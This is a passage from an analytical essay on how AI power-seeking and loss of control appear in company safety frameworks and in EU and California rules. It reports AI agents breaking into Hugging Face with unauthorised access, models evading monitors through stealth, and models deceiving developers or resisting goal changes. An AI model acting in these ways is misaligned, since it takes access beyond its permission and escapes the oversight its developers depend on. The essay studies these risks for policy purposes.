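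The company therefore gave the idea more weight in its rules while rating the danger lower. The most important change is the loss of the second level, which marked the point where reading a model's reasoning stops being a safeguard. Version 3.1 has no separate level for this, although assessors may consider whether a model could get around the company's defences.

### How a claim about goals becomes a duty

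Under version 3.1 the translation has six steps:

1. *The worry about goals.* A model with a goal its makers didn't intend might find it useful to undermine their control. The framework treats this as a scenario to guard against and makes no claim about how likely it is.
2. *The abilities needed.* To do this, the model would need situational awareness, meaning that it can discover and use details of the setting it runs in, and stealth, meaning that it can get around basic oversight.
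3. *The threshold.* The model reaches the level when it has enough of both that the company can't rule out its significantly undermining human control.
4. *The test.* The company runs "early warning evaluations" before it first releases a new frontier model, and runs more if a later version is much more capable. It tries to give the model enough tools and computing power to show what it can do.
5. *The duty.* If the model has reached the level, the company periodically assesses the remaining risk. It may consider what the model tends to do, what it can do and how good the defences are. It must also cover risky uses inside Google, such as building security systems. If the risk from these is unacceptable, it adds safeguards.
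6. *The decision.* An internal governance body has to find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model or puts it to a high-risk use internally.

The first four steps don't require anyone to know the model's goals, which is an advantage because nobody has a reliable way to determine them. If a model is told to get a forbidden change past a monitor and succeeds in 30 out of 100 staged attempts, it may well have reached the level, even if it has never tried to do this on its own.

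The model's goals matter again at the fifth step, where the company can accept the risk if its defences are good enough or if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. But a model reaches this level partly because it might be able to hide what it is doing, which makes its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of its propensities. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that asking the model wouldn't help much either. Good defences are therefore a safer reason to accept the risk, but the framework lets the company rely on its judgement of the model's propensities instead.

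The rule also doesn't cover further development of a model, since Google needs to find the risk acceptable only before external release and high-risk internal use. A test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in might count as development at Google, in which case the rule wouldn't apply.

### The reasoning behind the levels

The fullest account of Google DeepMind's thinking is a long technical paper from April 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, discuss systems that match the best 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and consider it plausible that developers will build such systems by 2030. They divide the risks by who or what is at fault:

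- Misuse: a user tells the AI to do harm that its developer doesn't want.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer doesn't want.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and no single one of them could have prevented it by acting differently.

In Shah and colleagues' paper, an AI that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance has made a mistake. Carlsmith's grid AI, which neglects town B, would probably count as misaligned, because the paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include a model acting, as if by instinct, on a bias it picked up in training. Neither system seeks power. The paper treats power-seeking as one possible form of misalignment and supports it with the older argument that training is likely to reinforce seeking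 resources and influence, citing Omohundro.

Their remedy has two parts. Developers first try to train a model with the right goals. In case that fails, they also limit the model's access and monitor its work, as a company would with an employee it doesn't trust. Yudkowsky and Bostrom hoped to get a machine's values right in advance. The second part doesn't depend on this, and is closer to Carlsmith's "option control".

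Two of the paper's core contributors, Victoria Krakovna and Turner, worked on the theorems about power-seeking. Turner's involvement doesn't contradict his 2024 memo, because someone can think that counting goals is almost no help in predicting what training will produce and still want a second line of defence.

Thresholds only work if models don't jump past them between tests. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that general ability grows fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research. They point out that sudden jumps are rare in the history of technology and that broad measures of AI ability have been fairly predictable. On single tasks, they found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step, and at least one of those followed a more than tenfold increase in training.

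This directly contradicts Yudkowsky, whose arguments for a sudden takeoff they discuss. They accept that AI could speed up its own development enormously. Their claim is about progress per unit of effort, so a company could still see a great deal of progress in a few weeks, and testing "before the first release" might then come too late. If this happens, they plan to have AI systems do more of the safety work. They also put off dealing with superintelligence, the subject of most of the original argument.

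### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no category for power-seeking. The company tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It lists autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards only as subjects for research. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post published the same month, welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the previous version covered in one sentence. But it calls the proposed safeguards inadequate and notes that only the cybersecurity category would trigger them.

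Events in 2026 made that choice look better. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for tightening control over training: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which OpenAI confirmed on 1 September. Hacking is an obvious way for software to gain power, so a threshold for hacking covers some of the risk of power-seeking. But it wouldn't catch a model that gained influence by persuading people, or one that people trusted with more and more of the company's accounts.

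OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses different vocabulary. It covers cyber offence, chemical and similar weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI describes it as a public document aimed at specific regulatory obligations. Its section titles fit that description, since they use the European Union's term "systemic risk" and California's term "critical safety incident". OpenAI appears to have made loss of control one of its risk tiers because regulators had already made it a heading.

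In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own because it is misaligned. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not completely negligible, based on evidence about both what the model can do and what it tends to do. In 2026, the company made such risk reports a central part of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

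In January 2026 Anthropic also published a constitution, which Carlsmith helped to write, for its Claude models. It is addressed to Claude and tells it, among other things, not to seek or keep power without authorisation, and not to undermine people's ability to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Claude may object, but only openly. In Carlsmith's terms, these rules are meant to give the model inhibitions. The text of the rules doesn't show whether training will make those inhibitions strong enough.

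### Loss of control as the heading

Governments have mostly chosen the term "loss of control," which is broader than "power-seeking." The first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, appeared in January 2025 and has a section on loss of control. It covers both AI systems that actively undermine human control, like Carlsmith's power-seekers, and people who hand over so many decisions that they stop exercising control, as in Christiano's first story. The second edition, from February 2026, keeps the heading.

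The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does use the word. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A claim about goals passes through it like this:

1. *Heading.* Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always consider for their most capable models, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
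2. *Cause.* An appendix lists possible sources of risk. Power-seeking appears among a model's propensities, next to harmful resistance to having its goals changed.
3. *Test.* The company has to study each risk, which includes running evaluations of the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. *Threshold.* The company sets its own risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and decides in advance what it will accept.
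5. *Duty.* If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it or hold the model back. It also has to report its assessment to the EU's AI Office.

The code names power-seeking as a tendency but leaves the company to decide how to measure it and how much is acceptable. Someone who rejects Omohundro's argument could still sign the code, look for power-seeking and report finding none.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, addresses conduct and damage and doesn't mention power-seeking, so applying it doesn't require a theory of a model's motives. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to be of a listed kind, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish how they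 manage such risks, including the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. They must also report certain incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that SB 53, the EU code, a US Senate bill and several company policies use the term "loss of control" with no shared understanding of what it means in practice. Its report, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), proposes three grades. A "deviation" causes harm too small or too brief to count as a national event by the standards of US security agencies. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible.

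These grades sort events by how bad they are and whether anyone can stop them, which is useful to emergency planners, who have to respond before anyone knows the cause. The July break-in looks like a deviation, since Hugging Face shut the agents out within days. But the same behaviour could belong to any of the three grades, depending on how capable the model is and how soon people notice. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. It also finds no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

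Google DeepMind now uses the heading "Loss of Control" too. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) puts the tests for the domain its framework calls "ML R&D and Misalignment" under that heading. The same section has an alignment assessment that covers cheating and overreach. Those terms are milder than "power-seeking" and fit the behaviour of recent models better.

### People who use AI to seize power

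People could also use an obedient AI to take power for themselves, and the usual remedies for misalignment may make this easier. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma about AI capable enough to dominate humanity. If the AI is misaligned, instrumental convergence gives it a reason to disempower people. If it does exactly what its owners want, they will have more power than anyone ever has, and probably no human can be trusted with that much.

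Shah and colleagues' four categories have no obvious place for a coup that a company or government carries out using a model it built. Misuse and misalignment both involve harm that the developer doesn't want, but this coup would have the developer's full approval. It also wouldn't be a mistake or a structural risk, since one person's decision could have prevented it. The paper says its categories aren't exhaustive, but this is a serious case to leave out.

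Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude must never help a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and it should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. This is in tension with the rule against resisting correction. A model that refuses its developer can check the developer's power, but only if it judges correctly what is legitimate. Anthropic addresses the tension by allowing Claude to decline to take part but not to deceive or sabotage anyone to get its way. That seems the right limit, though a developer intent on seizing power could retrain the model first.

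### The documents side by side

| Document | Date | Is power-seeking named? | How the idea appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | September 2025 | Not in its misalignment section, which uses "instrumental reasoning" | Capability threshold, illustrative only |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | April 2026 | Not in its misalignment section, which uses "stealth and situational awareness" | Capability threshold with duties attached |
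| Shah and colleagues, technical paper | April 2025 | Described as seeking resources and influence | Explanation |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | April 2025 | Not as a tracked category | Indirectly, through thresholds for abilities such as hacking |
| Anthropic, pilot sabotage report | October 2025 | The heading is sabotage | Propensity and capability |
| Anthropic, Claude's constitution | January 2026 | Yes, as seeking power without authorisation | Rule of conduct for the model |
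| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Yes | Propensity, under loss of control |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | No | Conduct that developers must plan for and report |

### Whether policy should rest on the idea

The argument for writing power-seeking into policy is that people can see it before a catastrophe, when there is still time to act. A model's goals are hidden, but gaining unauthorised access, moving money and starting extra copies of itself all leave traces. If RAND is right that containment gets harder once a system controls resources, the time to respond is while it is gathering them. If a rule had treated unauthorised access as an alarm in itself, OpenAI's staff would at least have known what to look for in July 2026.

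Thorstad objects that AI risk has received more political attention than the power-seeking argument justifies. He cites the 2023 UK summit, the more than $600 million that went to the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. He considers power-seeking one of only two central arguments for existential risk from AI, and thinks the other, about runaway self-improvement, also has problems.

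Turner made the same complaint from inside the field. In a 2024 memo, he worried that lobbyists and researchers were in Washington asking for laws on the basis of unsound arguments, and he quoted members of Congress who had called the field's findings "often self-referential". He wrote that if people stopped expecting training to produce scheming AIs by accident, they could rely more on experiments with each new system, use AI more freely as a tool, and stop demanding methods that could expose even a perfect deceiver. A law written for scheming AIs might therefore address the wrong problem. He worried more about dangers such as companies deliberately building agents for large projects, states misusing AI, and power concentrating in automated systems and among their owners.

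How much these objections matter depends on what a policy costs. Let *p* be the chance of the harm, *H* its size, *r* the share of the risk that the policy removes and *C* the policy's cost. The policy is worth having, on a simple reckoning, if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Suppose the harm would be $100 billion, and monitoring costs $50 million and halves the risk. Monitoring is worth its cost if the chance of harm is above 0.1%. A ban that removed all the risk for $200 billion would never be worth it, because it would cost more than the harm. If the harm were $10 trillion, the ban would be worth its cost at any chance above 2%. Someone who accepts Thorstad's criticisms can still support monitoring. Supporting a ban requires a much better argument or a much larger estimate of the harm, and people who fear extinction make that larger estimate.

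Most existing rules demand little of companies. They require tests, reports and monitoring, which a company can carry out without believing that its model has goals of its own. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to SB 1047's supporters, or to Yudkowsky and Soares's call for governments to stop the work, than to the EU code or Google DeepMind's framework. It still applies to those in part, because nobody would test a model for stealth without some suspicion that a model might use it, and such testing takes effort away from the misuse and concentration of power that Turner ranks higher.

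Turner himself accepts one rule of this kind. He thinks it reasonable to regulate or set standards so that "if we observe autonomous power-seeking, then we take decisive and specific countermeasures". This rule doesn't depend on a theorem or forecast about power-seeking, because it takes effect only when someone observes the behaviour. He also wants researchers to keep testing for scheming, but he opposes legislating as if scheming were probable.

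The July break-in shows why a rule like Turner's needs a definition of "power-seeking". The rule would have applied to those agents on the first day if the term means gaining access, money or copies that nobody authorised, but it might never have applied if the term means wanting control for its own sake or planning to keep it. The first definition is better for a regulator, who can use logs to check whether it has been met. It would also cover some models that were merely overeager, so the first countermeasure would have to be modest, such as stopping the run and finding out what happened.

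A rule that applies only after people observe a model scheming is weak against a model that schemes well enough to avoid being observed, as Turner's opponents would point out. Google DeepMind's threshold addresses this weakness because it applies as soon as a model *could* evade basic oversight, whether or not anyone has caught it trying. The two rules work best together, because people can wait to see what models do while models are poor at hiding it, and the test for stealth shows when waiting is no longer safe.
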